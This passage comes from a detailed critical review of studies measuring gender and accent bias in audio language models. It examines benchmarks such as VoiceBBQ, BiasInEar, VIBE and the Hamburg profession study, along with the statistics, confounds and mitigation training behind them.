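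VoiceBBQ also does not control for misheard words, because Choi and colleagues did not compare word error rates between voices or test the models on transcripts of the recordings. Some recordings last up to 40 seconds, but Whisper's encoder accepts only 30 seconds at a time. Unless the software split the longer recordings, the models missed the end of the longest stories and would have missed more when the voice was slower.

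### Does a frozen encoder explain the difference?

Choi and colleagues think LLaMA-Omni is more sensitive to the speaker's voice because its Whisper encoder is frozen and a simple adapter passes the speaker's characteristics to the language model with little change. They suggest that further training of Qwen2-Audio's encoder made that model less sensitive to the voice.

However, the same paper predicts the opposite in its methods section. It argues that a frozen encoder and a light adapter make sound less likely to affect LLaMA-Omni's reasoning, while joint training could preserve information about gender and accent in Qwen2-Audio and carry it through the network. The results contradicted this prediction, and the paper then used the same design difference to explain them. Because this explanation could fit either result, the observed result gives it little support.

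There is also direct evidence that Qwen2-Audio retains speaker information. Banerjee and colleagues' probe could still detect the speaker's gender after the model's adapter, and the model nearly always named it correctly. LLaMA-Omni failed to detect gender in a separate study. A model's ability to name gender is different from the effect of gender on its other answers, but these findings make it hard to argue that only LLaMA-Omni receives the information.

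The paper's conclusion offers a second explanation, that Qwen2-Audio's pooling layer dilutes speaker information. This layer averages pairs of neighbouring vectors. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part c that stays constant through the recording, such as a cue to vocal-tract length, and a part uₜ that changes with the speech sounds. The average of two vectors is then

(c + u₁ + c + u₂) / 2 = c + (u₁ + u₂) / 2

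Pooling leaves the constant part unchanged and tends to shrink the changing part, so it should remove detail about individual sounds more easily than it removes gender.

The two models differ in many other ways, including their language models, adapters and training data. LLaMA-Omni was trained on 200,000 spoken instructions with short answers, while Qwen2-Audio was trained on many kinds of audio task. LLaMA-Omni was also much less accurate, answering 53 to 66 percent of the disambiguated items correctly, depending on the category, compared with 72 to 95 percent for Qwen2-Audio. A small effect can change an answer that a model has low confidence in, so the same voice effect inside both models would change more of LLaMA-Omni's answers.

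A developer could test the explanation properly by training one model twice on the same data, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and playing both versions the same matched recordings. VoiceBBQ shows that LLaMA-Omni's answers to some questions depend on the voice, but it does not show which part of the model is responsible.

### Gender and accent compared with option order

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (February 2026) covers more models, with nine from Google, Mistral and Microsoft, all released by 2025. It tests them in English, Chinese and Korean. Its dataset, BiasInEar, uses general knowledge questions with one correct answer out of four, so it measures whether the voice affects accuracy rather than whether it triggers stereotypes.

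The dataset has 400 questions in 28 versions each, for a total of 11,200. The versions combine seven accents across the three languages, two voices (one male and one female) and two orders of the answer options. In the reversed order, the last option becomes A and the first becomes D.

Averaging the published accuracies for English gives the differences below, in percentage points.

| Model | Female minus male voice | Indian minus American accent | Original minus reversed options |
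|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | −0.8 | −1.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | −1.0 | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| Voxtral Small | −0.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Voxtral Mini | −0.7 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 1.9 | −0.6 | 2.2 |

The gender differences are all below two points, with four models doing better with the female voice and five with the male one. Because there was only one voice of each gender, even a reliable difference could come from the individual voices rather than their gender. Reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy in all nine models. Language mattered far more than voice gender or option order. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80 percent of questions correctly in English, 63 percent in Chinese and 62 percent in Korean.

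The accent differences are also small but more consistent. Eight models were less accurate with the Indian accent than with the American one, and the ninth did equally well with both. This is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments, because all nine were tested on the same synthetic recordings. A few badly pronounced questions in the Indian accent could have lowered all the scores.

A model can be about equally accurate across voices but get different questions wrong for each one. The study therefore also measures agreement between answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the answers always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. For gender and accent, kappa was between about 0.4 and 0.8, so changing the voice changed a fair number of answers even where it barely affected accuracy.

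Kappa was negative for option order, which the researchers take as a sign of strong sensitivity. The negative value is probably partly an artefact. Reversing the options moves an answer from A to D, so a model that chooses the same answer both times gives two different letters. The published entropies suggest that the calculation compared these letters rather than the content of the answers. Entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same letter and 1 if it uses all four equally. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged about 0.3 within one option order and about 0.66 when both orders were mixed, although accuracy was similar in both cases. If the calculation had compared content, mixing the orders should have raised the entropy much less.

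The study's other main measure, the average pairwise entropy shift (APES), is the difference in entropy between conditions, such as two voices:

APES = average of |H(condition 1) − H(condition 2)| over all pairs of conditions

In English, changing the option order produced an APES 1.5 to 2 times as high as changing the accent did. However, APES does not detect the clearest kind of voice effect. If a model always chose A for the male voice and B for the female voice, its entropy would be 0 for both voices, so the APES would also be 0. The accuracies are therefore the best evidence in this study that option order matters more than gender or accent.

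The researchers also tested whether answers would be more stable in a cascade, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B transcribed each recording before answering from the text. Agreement between genders and between accents rose in both models. This is consistent with sound causing some of the changes, but it doesn't separate the effect of the voice from that of misheard words. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step also raised kappa, by 19 percent for gender and 20.5 percent for accent.

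### When the preferred position depends on the voice

Option order becomes a bigger problem if its effect differs between men's and women's voices. Researchers found signs of such a difference using *Spoken Stereoset* (2024), an early benchmark in which only the voice conveys the speaker's gender. In one item, a woman's voice says, "I walked into my kitchen," and the model chooses among three continuations. In the stereotyped option, the speaker serves dinner. In the anti-stereotyped option, she drinks a beer from the fridge. The third option is an irrelevant sentence about a ribbon. According to Choi and colleagues, most models in the original study showed minimal bias overall, with a slight tendency towards stereotypes.

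*When Voice Matters* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) tested Qwen2-Audio on 732 of these gender items and varied the order of the options. The model tended to avoid the first option whatever it contained, even when the options were labelled with numbers instead of letters. With some prompts, position affected the choice so strongly that it hid any preference for or against stereotypes.

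The avoidance was stronger for women's voices. The distribution of choices differed significantly between men's and women's voices at all five settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers. The effect was modest, with Cramér's V falling from 0.098 at the lowest temperature to 0.063 at the highest. Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and it would be 0.10 if one group chose an option 55 percent of the time and another group of the same size chose it 45 percent of the time.

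The p-values probably overstate how certain the result is. The p-values and the values of V together imply about 2,200 answers, three times the number of recordings, so the test seems to have counted answers to several prompts about the same recording as independent. It also compared the totals for men's and women's voices instead of pairing answers to the same sentence. With three voices per gender, a permutation test on speakers could not have given a p-value below 0.10.

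The finding still matters for how researchers design these tests. If a model avoids option A more often for women, and the stereotyped answer is A in most items, the model will seem to stereotype women less, even though the difference comes only from the answer's position. Shuffling the options reduces the problem on average, but showing every item in all six possible orders completely removes the imbalance in answer positions.

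In a second test, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio decide, for example, whether a speaker was a dentist or a dental hygienist. At the lowest temperature, the average probability of the stereotyped answer was 0.77 for women's voices and 0.60 for men's. The test used only 60 recordings. The written question also contained "she" for women and "he" for men, so the pronoun rather than the voice could explain the difference.

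### How far a chosen letter generalises

Multiple-choice questions are good for detecting that a speaker's voice changed a model's answer. The options are the same for every speaker, no judge has to interpret a long answer, and thousands of paired items can reveal small effects. If the story contains the right answer, as in BBQ's disambiguated items, a change from right to wrong is also clearly a fault.

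VoiceBBQ is less useful for finding out how a model treats the person speaking, because the voice belongs to a narrator and the question concerns other people in the story. If LLaMA-Omni is more likely to call a poor character dishonest when a man tells the story, the voice has affected the answer, but the answer does not disadvantage the man. In an experiment about promotions or advice, the model's answer would have to affect the speaker's own interests.

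Recording only the chosen option also misses changes in the model's confidence. A drop in an answer's probability from 90 to 60 percent can leave the choice unchanged, while a drop from 51 to 49 percent can reverse it. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the probability of each option, as *When Voice Matters* did, but companies rarely give outsiders full access to these probabilities.

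Different multiple-choice tests can also rank the same models differently. In *Listen and Speak Fairly*, a cascade with GPT-4o had the lowest bias score on BBQ's disambiguated items about men and women. But on sentence continuations, it chose the stereotyped option over the anti-stereotyped one 72.6 percent of the time, the highest rate in the study. Qwen-Audio was almost evenly split, at 50.7 percent, but it chose irrelevant continuations or failed to give a usable answer much more often.

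Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, tested whether behaviour on one such test carries over to another. They trained Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and LTU-AS to choose a particular kind of answer, such as the anti-stereotyped one. The training changed only the language model, not the encoder.

After training on Spoken StereoSet, Qwen2-Audio chose the anti-stereotyped option for at least 99 percent of new items from the same benchmark. But on a test about occupations, its share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 26.7 to 53.3 percent for men's voices and only from 23.3 to 25.0 percent for women's. A developer who looked only at the first test would conclude that the training had removed the bias for everyone.

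The researchers trained LLaMA-Omni on the occupation test to answer that the person's identity could not be determined. When they then tested it on Spoken StereoSet, it answered "D: None of the above" more than 70 percent of the time, although the only options were A, B and C.

The same researchers also asked the trained models for open-ended answers, including career advice and stories, and had another language model score them. Training against stereotypes on multiple-choice questions produced some of the intended changes in these answers, but the changes were inconsistent across tasks, and some scores moved in the wrong direction. The experiment tested whether trained behaviour transfers, so an untrained model's choices may still predict its open-ended answers. Even so, a good multiple-choice score, especially after training on similar questions, is weak evidence that a model will give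 men and women equally good advice.

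## Descriptions of the speaker and suggestions to the speaker

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ask models to describe the speaker or to suggest hobbies, purchases or careers to them. A stereotyped answer in these tasks affects the speaker directly, unlike in VoiceBBQ.

### Lawyer or legal assistant

In March 2026, a team led from the University of Hamburg published *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*. The researchers played 1,370 recordings to eight models that were current in November 2025. Each man's recording had a matching woman's recording with the same words, the same accent and a similar length. Real speakers with British or American accents made 970 of the recordings, and a speech synthesis program made the other 400. The recordings contained everyday speech unrelated to any profession.

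After each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were professions from the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". For each field, the researchers used US labour statistics to pick the occupations with the lowest and highest shares of women. Another twelve pairs were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". With three wordings of each question, every model gave 49,320 answers about professions and as many about adjectives.

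The table gives the log odds ratios, which are positive when the choices follow the stereotype. For four models, the researchers repeated the test in writing, putting a typical man's or woman's name before the words.

| Model | Professions, voice | Professions, written name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
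| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.08 | | 0.08 | |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.04 | | 0.01 | |
| Voxtral | 0.03 | | −0.04 | |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 0.02 | | −0.01 | |

A log odds ratio of 0.63 means the odds of Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing the male-dominated profession were 1.88 times as high for men's voices as for women's. If the model chose each kind of profession half the time overall, it would pick the male-dominated one for about 58 percent of men and 42 percent of women. For written names, the log odds ratio of 0.23 means the odds were 1.26 times as high for men as for women, or about 53 percent and 47 percent under the same assumption.

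The score measures how strongly a model links men's voices with male-dominated work, which is not always better work. A lawyer usually earns more than a legal assistant, but in another pair, "construction manager" is not clearly a better job than "human resources manager".

The study's 95 percent interval for the 0.63 runs from 0.59 to 0.67. That is about the width expected from 49,320 independent answers, but each recording supplied 36 of them. In the worst case, where all 36 answers vary together, the interval would be six times as wide, from about 0.41 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro's effect is large enough to remain significant after this correction. The small effects for GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 are not, although the study reports them as significant.

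LLaMA-Omni2, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant effect for either kind of term. Taken at face value, their intervals rule out a gap of more than about two percentage points between men's and women's voices. LLaMA-Omni2's result does not contradict the voice effects found in VoiceBBQ, because VoiceBBQ tested its predecessor, LLaMA-Omni.

Qwen2-Audio's score may partly reflect the order of the terms. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that this model avoids the first option, especially for women's voices. The sample question in the Hamburg study lists the male-typed word first ("logical or emotional"). If the researchers kept that order throughout, this tendency alone would make the model choose the female-typed word more often for women.

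The researchers conclude that voice amplifies bias beyond what text produces. Voice had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons, though the difference was not significant for GPT-4o Audio's adjectives. The exception was GPT-4o Audio's professions, which were far more stereotyped with a written name than with a voice. This model also refused to name a speaker's gender, which the researchers attribute to a deliberate safeguard. A safeguard against using the voice would not apply to a written name, which could explain the exception.

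### Profiles of two speakers

In a second experiment, the models received audio of a man and a woman saying the same words, one after the other, in both orders. The models had to write a short profile of each speaker and then assign two roles. In one scenario, the speakers were a young married couple running two workshops, and the model chose who would lead the workshop on home life and who would lead the one on careers.

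In career scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about three stereotyped choices for every anti-stereotyped one. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's profiles, the odds of the word "analytical" were about 11 times as high for men as for women, and the odds of "authoritative" were about 10 times as high. The odds of "engaging" were about 6 times as high for women as for men, and the odds of "collaborative" were about 5 times as high.

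These effects are much larger than those for single recordings, probably because of the experiment's design. The prompt requires the model to tell apart two people who have said exactly the same thing, so it can only use their voices or the order in which they spoke. A model that hears one caller at a time doesn't have to do this. The researchers also tested only models that were good at recognising gender.

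### Raising and lowering the pitch

The researchers then sorted the recordings by pitch into eight groups of equal size. For professions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed term for 49.9 percent of the lowest voices (84 to 104 hertz) and 68.2 percent of the highest (208 to 515 hertz). For adjectives, the share rose from 46.7 to 61.2 percent. All eight models chose female-typed terms more often for the highest voices than for the lowest. In the three models without a significant gender effect, the difference was between 2.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

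Sorting by pitch undoes the matching, because the lowest and highest groups no longer contain the same sentences. It also can't separate pitch from gender, since most of the lowest voices belong to men and most of the highest to women.

An experiment on the adjectives avoids both problems by editing the recordings. The researchers lowered the pitch of the highest group's recordings in steps, from a median of 219 hertz to 99 hertz, the median of the lowest group. The share of female-typed adjectives fell fairly steadily in every model. In Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell to 47.1 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for naturally low voices. The remaining difference was not significant in any model.

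That last result is weaker than it sounds. For each model, the researchers picked the step at which the edited voices came closest to the naturally low ones and tested the difference there. On average, that step came after about 81 percent of the full reduction. Choosing the best match makes any remaining difference hard to find, so the steady fall is better evidence than the final tests.

The editing software itself also altered the models' choices, even when the pitch change was too small to hear, so the researchers passed the comparison voices through the same software. For the lowest voices, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of female-typed adjectives was 25.2 percent with the original recordings and 34.2 percent after the inaudible edit. This 9-point change is larger than the 7.9-point gap between the model's lowest and highest groups. Researchers who edited only one set of voices could easily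 mistake such an artefact for a gender effect.

With that control, the experiment is good evidence that the sound of a voice causes part of the difference, because the words and the speakers stayed the same. But the software lowered all frequencies together, including the formants, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pitch. The edited voices sound as if they came from someone with a vocal tract more than twice as long.

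It also doesn't establish that a model first decides the speaker is a woman and then picks a matching adjective. When the researchers asked the models for the speaker's gender, the share of "female" answers also fell with the pitch, but the sound could affect the gender answer and the adjective separately.

### Does recognising gender lead to stereotyping?

The Hamburg researchers argue that a model can treat men and women differently by voice only if it picks up gender from the sound. In their data, models that named the speaker's gender correctly more than 80 percent of the time had much higher log odds ratios than the rest, whose ratios were near zero. Accuracy ranged from 36 percent for LLaMA-Omni2 to 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Voxtral at 53.5 percent. Models score higher on popular benchmarks for recognising gender, so developers who train for high scores may also be training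 their models to discriminate.

The comparison covers only seven models, because GPT-4o Audio would not answer. Two of the seven are versions of Gemini and two are versions of MERaLiON, so even fewer are independent cases. The models also differ in size and training. The researchers note that stereotyping was strongest in larger, more capable models, and a capable model may be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. Its answers may simply depend more on the recording, while a weaker model gives the same word whoever is speaking.

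The prompts also make a link between the speaker's gender and the model's choice more likely, because they ask for a judgement of the speaker after a recording whose words contain no relevant information. A model that recognises gender then has little else to base its choice on. It might ignore the speaker's gender if the request did not mention the speaker.

A better test changes how well a single model recognises gender and as little else as possible. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher came close to this in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (October 2026). They trained the encoders of three models to hide the speaker's gender, then repeated the forced choices with the 970 real recordings from the Hamburg study.

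| Model | Gender named correctly, before | After | Log odds ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% | 46.0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% | 54.5% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4% | 50.8% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Stereotyping fell in all three models, which supports the idea that they were using gender information. It fell least in Nvidia's Nemotron, where the training was least successful at hiding gender. After the training, Nemotron often declined to answer, but it was still right 80.8 percent of the time when it did.

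The training also taught the models to give short answers to general questions about audio. Al Ali and colleagues did not train a comparison version on those questions alone, so some of the drop could have another cause. But the questions are unlikely to have caused an improvement, because the researchers found stereotyped answers among the training examples.

The "before" columns, however, contradict a general rule that better recognition means more stereotyping. Qwen3-Omni recognised gender almost perfectly but had the lowest log odds ratio of the three models. Qwen2-Audio was the worst at recognising gender and stereotyped the most. Three models are too few to establish the opposite pattern.

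*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, October 2026) gives examples of models that recognise a speaker's gender but hardly use it. The study tested eight models, including Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and DeSTA2.5-Audio, with synthetic voices. On average, the models correctly identified the gender of 95.2 percent of female speakers and 83.2 percent of male speakers. They then answered the questions in a cleaned-up version of Spoken Stereoset.

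When the models heard the recording instead of reading a transcript, their share of stereotyped choices rose by 2.1 points for female speakers and fell by 1.4 points for male speakers. Both changes favour female-typed continuations, so they look more like a general shift than a response to the speaker's gender. Stating the speaker's gender in the prompt raised the share by 4.7 points for female speakers and 3.4 points for male speakers. Most of the models' preferences were already present with text alone.

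The models often failed to use the speaker's gender even when the task required it. Ambilduke and colleagues asked them to pick a suitable product for the speaker from options that differed only in a label, such as "men's" or "women's" razor. The models chose correctly for 66.4 percent of women and 51.1 percent of men, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They did well for both groups when the gender was written in the prompt.

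The gap between recognition and use was even clearer for age. Qwen3-Omni correctly classified 88.1 percent of elderly speakers but chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53.1 percent of the time. The latter figure rose to 85.3 percent when the prompt stated the speaker's age.

Most of this stereotyping therefore seems to require access to gender information, but how much occurs also depends on the associations the language model learned from text and on whether the question leads it to apply them to the speaker. A developer could in principle reduce stereotyping while keeping gender recognition, though a model that responds evenly to men and women today may become less even as it learns to use the voice more.

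### How users feel about it

The Hamburg study also includes a survey of 1,000 people in the United States, half of them aged 60 or over. Thirty-four percent of respondents said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them. The most common reason was that speaking is faster than typing.

The researchers then asked whether people would still use voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred attributes such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its answers. Overall, 43.6 percent said they would avoid it. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8 percent gave the most negative answer, compared with 8.3 percent of daily users. Men's odds of giving a more negative answer were about a third lower than women's, and people under 60 were more hesitant than older people.

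The researchers see a risk that voice features will put off some of the people they could help most, such as those who find typing difficult. The survey supports only part of this argument. Its participants were recruited through an online platform, so it missed people with the least access to technology. Participants were also asked about an inference they had just been told of, whereas most callers would never learn of it. The question also does not distinguish a welcome adjustment, such as slower speech, from a stereotype.

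### Hobbies, handbags and film roles

Choosing between two prepared terms can exaggerate a preference that a model would never express by itself. *VIBE*, of April 2026, therefore uses open-ended answers, and recordings of real people. Its five tasks are to:

- suggest three hobbies for the speaker;
- write a story about an imaginary person for the speaker;
- profile the speaker as a luxury shop's customer;
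- cast the speaker in a film;
- review the speaker as a job candidate.

A second language model extracts attributes such as hobbies, jobs or budgets from the answers. In a check of the hobby task, a human annotator agreed with 98 to 99 percent of the extracted attributes.

The scores are normalised total variation distances, from 0 (no difference between groups) to 100. The table shows five of the 11 models in the study's first version. Each cell gives the gender score first, then the accent score.

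| Model | Hobbies | Story | Shopping | Casting | Job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 46.8 / 27.4 | 20.2 / 19.4 | 28.8 / 7.7 | 22.2 / 8.3 | 7.1 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.6 / 3.3 | 38.1 / 4.5 | 21.7 / 9.6 | 5.2 / 5.3 | 3.8 / 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 / 13.5 | 7.2 / 4.2 | 14.6 / 5.7 | 11.5 / 3.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 6.5 / 4.0 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 3.7 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 2.6 | 0.5 / 1.9 |
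| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 2.5 / 3.9 | 1.6 / 2.2 | 4.1 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 | 0.4 / 1.7 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio more often suggested baking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. It directed women to the cosmetics and handbag departments and men to electronics and menswear. Its stories had more nurses, waitresses and librarians for women's voices, and more mechanics and jazz musicians for men's. However, the same model ignored intonation in Peng and Nuchged's test.

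Some differences are harmless. A shop assistant who sends a man to menswear is probably being helpful, but the score counts this the same as a link between women and nursing. The story task has a different problem, because its prompt in the revised version requires the model to give the character a gender, a race and an age, which draws attention to the attributes under study.

Voice had the least effect on job reviews. In the first version, the gender scores there were not significant for either Qwen2.5-Omni model or for the small Gemma-3n-E2B. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also showed no significant difference in hobbies. In the revised version, which covers 12 models, gender effects were significant almost everywhere except in job reviews.

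This does not show that the models would be fair in hiring. The "interview answers" were neutral sentences performed by actors, which gave the model nothing to assess, and a review can be varied naturally in fewer ways than a list of hobbies. The acting may also have influenced the gender scores in every task. Each actor performed the sentences in six emotions, and if the men and women expressed anger or sadness differently, a model could respond to that difference.

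The evidence on accent is weaker in the revised version. In the first version, which used 24 non-native speakers from six language backgrounds, 47 of 55 accent scores were significant. In the revised version, which used 406 speakers and a test that treats each speaker as a single observation, only about a third were. The first version had four speakers per accent, so its scores probably reflected individual voices to a large extent.

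*VIBE* compares non-native accents only with one another, so a model that gave all non-native speakers worse suggestions than it gave native speakers would still score near zero. The gender recordings feature actors, while the accent recordings feature people reading aloud, and this difference could partly explain the higher gender scores.

*VIBE* argues that open-ended tasks reveal bias that multiple-choice tests miss. In its first version, all ten open models had significant gender scores on the story task. According to the text, only four did on Spoken Stereoset, but the table marks six as significant and four as not. The story test also used 7,442 recordings, about ten times as many as Spoken Stereoset has gender items, so it could detect smaller effects. The score sizes are not comparable, so *VIBE* is only modest evidence that the format itself makes the difference.

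In *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested suggestions, using synthetic voices of different genders, ages and accents to ask four models for careers, courses and entertainment. They report larger differences between groups in these suggestions than in yes-or-no decisions. These results are hard to use because they measured suggestions by how well ranked lists agree and decisions by differences in approval, so a higher number for suggestions does not mean more bias than a lower number for decisions.

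The list measure also contains an error. With ten items per list, the printed formula cannot give a value above about 0.41, yet the average for every model and attribute is between 0.47 and 0.71. The text of the paper also swaps the results of Gemini and GPT-4o Audio. The study suggests that answers differ between voices, but its rankings of models and tasks are unreliable.

### When the words point to the other gender

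The recordings in the Hamburg study and *VIBE* contain neutral words, which leaves the voice as the main clue to the speaker. *Voice or Stereotype?*, published in September 2026, tests recordings in which the words also provide a clue. The researchers wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics without using any word that reveals the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage in English, Spanish and Mandarin, producing 180 recordings.

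Five models that answer in speech repeated, summarised, paraphrased and translated the passages. The researchers found that feminine topics did not reliably make a model's own voice sound more feminine. Three of the models have only one built-in voice, so their voices could not have changed. The voices of the two closed models, from OpenAI and Google, could have changed, but only 4 of 44 comparisons were significant, and one of those went against the stereotype.

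The topic did affect what the models said about the speaker. When asked to listen to the voice and answer "male" or "female", they answered wrongly at these rates:

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic contradicts voice: English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
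| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o Audio decides the speaker's gender from the content and not the voice. The paper's abstract states that every model does this, but Kimi-Audio always followed the voice in English and Spanish when voice and content conflicted, and Gemini followed the voice in more than half of the conflicts overall. Each language had only one voice per gender, so the differences between languages could come from the particular voices.

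The low error rates for matching topics do not prove that the models could detect the speaker's gender from the voice, although the researchers also treat them as proof. A model that used only the topic would do equally well on those recordings. The neutral topics are a better test. Gemini's error rate on them was 3 percent, so it clearly used the voice, while GLM-4-Voice's was 48 percent, which is close to chance.

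The pronouns in summaries also varied with the topic. GPT-4o Audio used "she" in 8 percent of its summaries of masculine topics and 52 percent of its summaries of feminine ones. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the shares were 26 and 86 percent.

These results are consistent with the voice effects found with neutral words, since a model that favors a competing clue over the voice can still be influenced by the voice when there is no such clue. Gemini 2.5 Live identified the speaker's gender almost perfectly after neutral passages, but followed the topic in about 42 percent of cases where topic and voice conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a related model, stereotyped speakers by voice in the Hamburg study, where the words gave no competing clue.

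The results for GPT-4o Audio are also consistent with each other. In the Hamburg study, it refused to name a speaker's gender and reacted weakly to voices but strongly to written names. If OpenAI trained it not to infer gender from sound, as a safeguard against judging people by their voices, it would have only the topic to go on when a prompt requires it to answer "male" or "female". This would explain the 100 percent error rate in English, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

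The lack of drift in the output voice has little bearing on either question, because a model's voice when it repeats a passage is separate from the profession or hobby it links with the speaker.

The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining variation. Voice effects were largest when models had to describe one speaker relative to another, and usually small when models reviewed a job candidate or continued a sentence. Most of these experiments attach a written question to an unrelated recording, but Al Ali and colleagues point out that real users usually speak the request itself. A caller who describes ten years of experience before asking about a promotion gives the model far more relevant information than an actor reading a neutral sentence, so the voice could have a much smaller effect.

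## Help, assessment scores and surgery recommendations

In three studies published between November 2025 and October 2026, the speech itself contains the request for advice, the interview or test answer, or the patient's symptoms that the model has to respond to.

### Advice in six accents

For *The Voice Behind the Words* (March 2026), Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues played their 960 cloned recordings to LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni and collected 2,880 replies. The 40 questions came from eight common situations in which people use an assistant. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, formality, respect and how capable the replying model assumed the user to be. Gemini was given the question and the reply but no information about the voice.

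The researchers first compared the accents with a Kruskal–Wallis test. It ranks all N scores together and asks whether the average rank R̄ₐ differs between accents by more than chance would produce:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σₐ nₐ (R̄ₐ − (N + 1)/2)²

Here nₐ is the number of replies to accent a. With six accents, H averages 5 if accent makes no difference. For helpfulness, H was 5.80 (p = 0.33), and accent accounted for about 0.2 percent of the variation in ranks. The other three ratings showed no significant accent effect either.

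This test could have missed a small effect because it does not pair replies to the same question. Many of the scores were 3, which also leaves little variation to explain.

In a sharper test, the judge compared two replies from the same model to the same question, asked in voices of the same gender but different accents. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Replies to Eastern European voices won 142 of these comparisons for helpfulness and lost 192, and they did worse than replies to each of the other five accents. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 0.7% of the time (binomial test, p = 0.007).

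The real p-value is probably higher. About 450 comparisons involved an Eastern European voice, but they used only 90 replies. Each reply was compared with five others, and a weak reply tends to lose all five. If the judge ranks six replies consistently, one reply's number of wins has a chance variance of 35/12 ≈ 2.9, while the binomial test assumes 1.25 because it treats the comparisons as independent. Correcting for this and for ties raises p to between about 0.05 and 0.07. The researchers also singled out the lowest of six accents after seeing the results. They used only three of the eight situations, and chose one of those because it had shown the largest differences in the first ratings.

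The judge rated 88 percent of the comparisons as ties on respect. If replies do differ by accent, the difference is in how useful the advice is rather than how polite it sounds.

In a third method, the judge read all six replies to a question and picked the best and the worst. A statistical model called Plackett–Luce converts such choices into a worth π for each accent. The probability that the judge picks the reply to accent a as the best of a set S is

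P(a is best in S) = πₐ / Σ_{b in S} π_b

If the judge favored no accent, each of the six would have a worth of 0.167. The worths calculated from its choices ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, and none differed significantly from that of US English.

Eighteen people then did the same task with four replies at a time, again without knowing anything about the voices. Their choices differed more between accents:

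| Accent of the voice | Worth according to human raters |
|---|---|
| Indian | 0.249 |
| US | 0.202 |
| Latin American | 0.157 |
| Southern British | 0.152 |
| Chinese | 0.126 |
| Eastern European | 0.114 |

These raters would prefer a reply to a US voice over a reply to an Eastern European voice about 64 percent of the time (0.202 / 0.316). The worths for Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) voices were significantly below the US one. People and the language model agreed on the worst reply in 61.4 percent of the 44 sets they had both judged, compared with 25 percent by chance.

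The Indian voices came first and the Southern British ones fourth, so the ranking does not look like a simple preference for native speakers. But people and the language model both put Eastern European voices at or near the bottom. Because the raters did not know whose question each reply answered, their choices are good evidence that the replies differed in quality.

They are much weaker evidence that accent was the reason, because each accent had only one cloned male voice and one cloned female voice. Replies to the Eastern European woman had the lowest average helpfulness, 3.15, and replies to the Southern British woman had the highest, 3.62, a gap of 0.47. If the 12 voices' averages varied at random with a standard deviation of only 0.14, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest would be about 0.46.

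The Eastern European man's average was 3.53, not far below the highest, so the low rating came mainly from one woman's voice. The two voices were closer in the pairwise comparisons, where her replies won 29.3 percent and the overall rate of 31.6 percent implies that his won about 34 percent.

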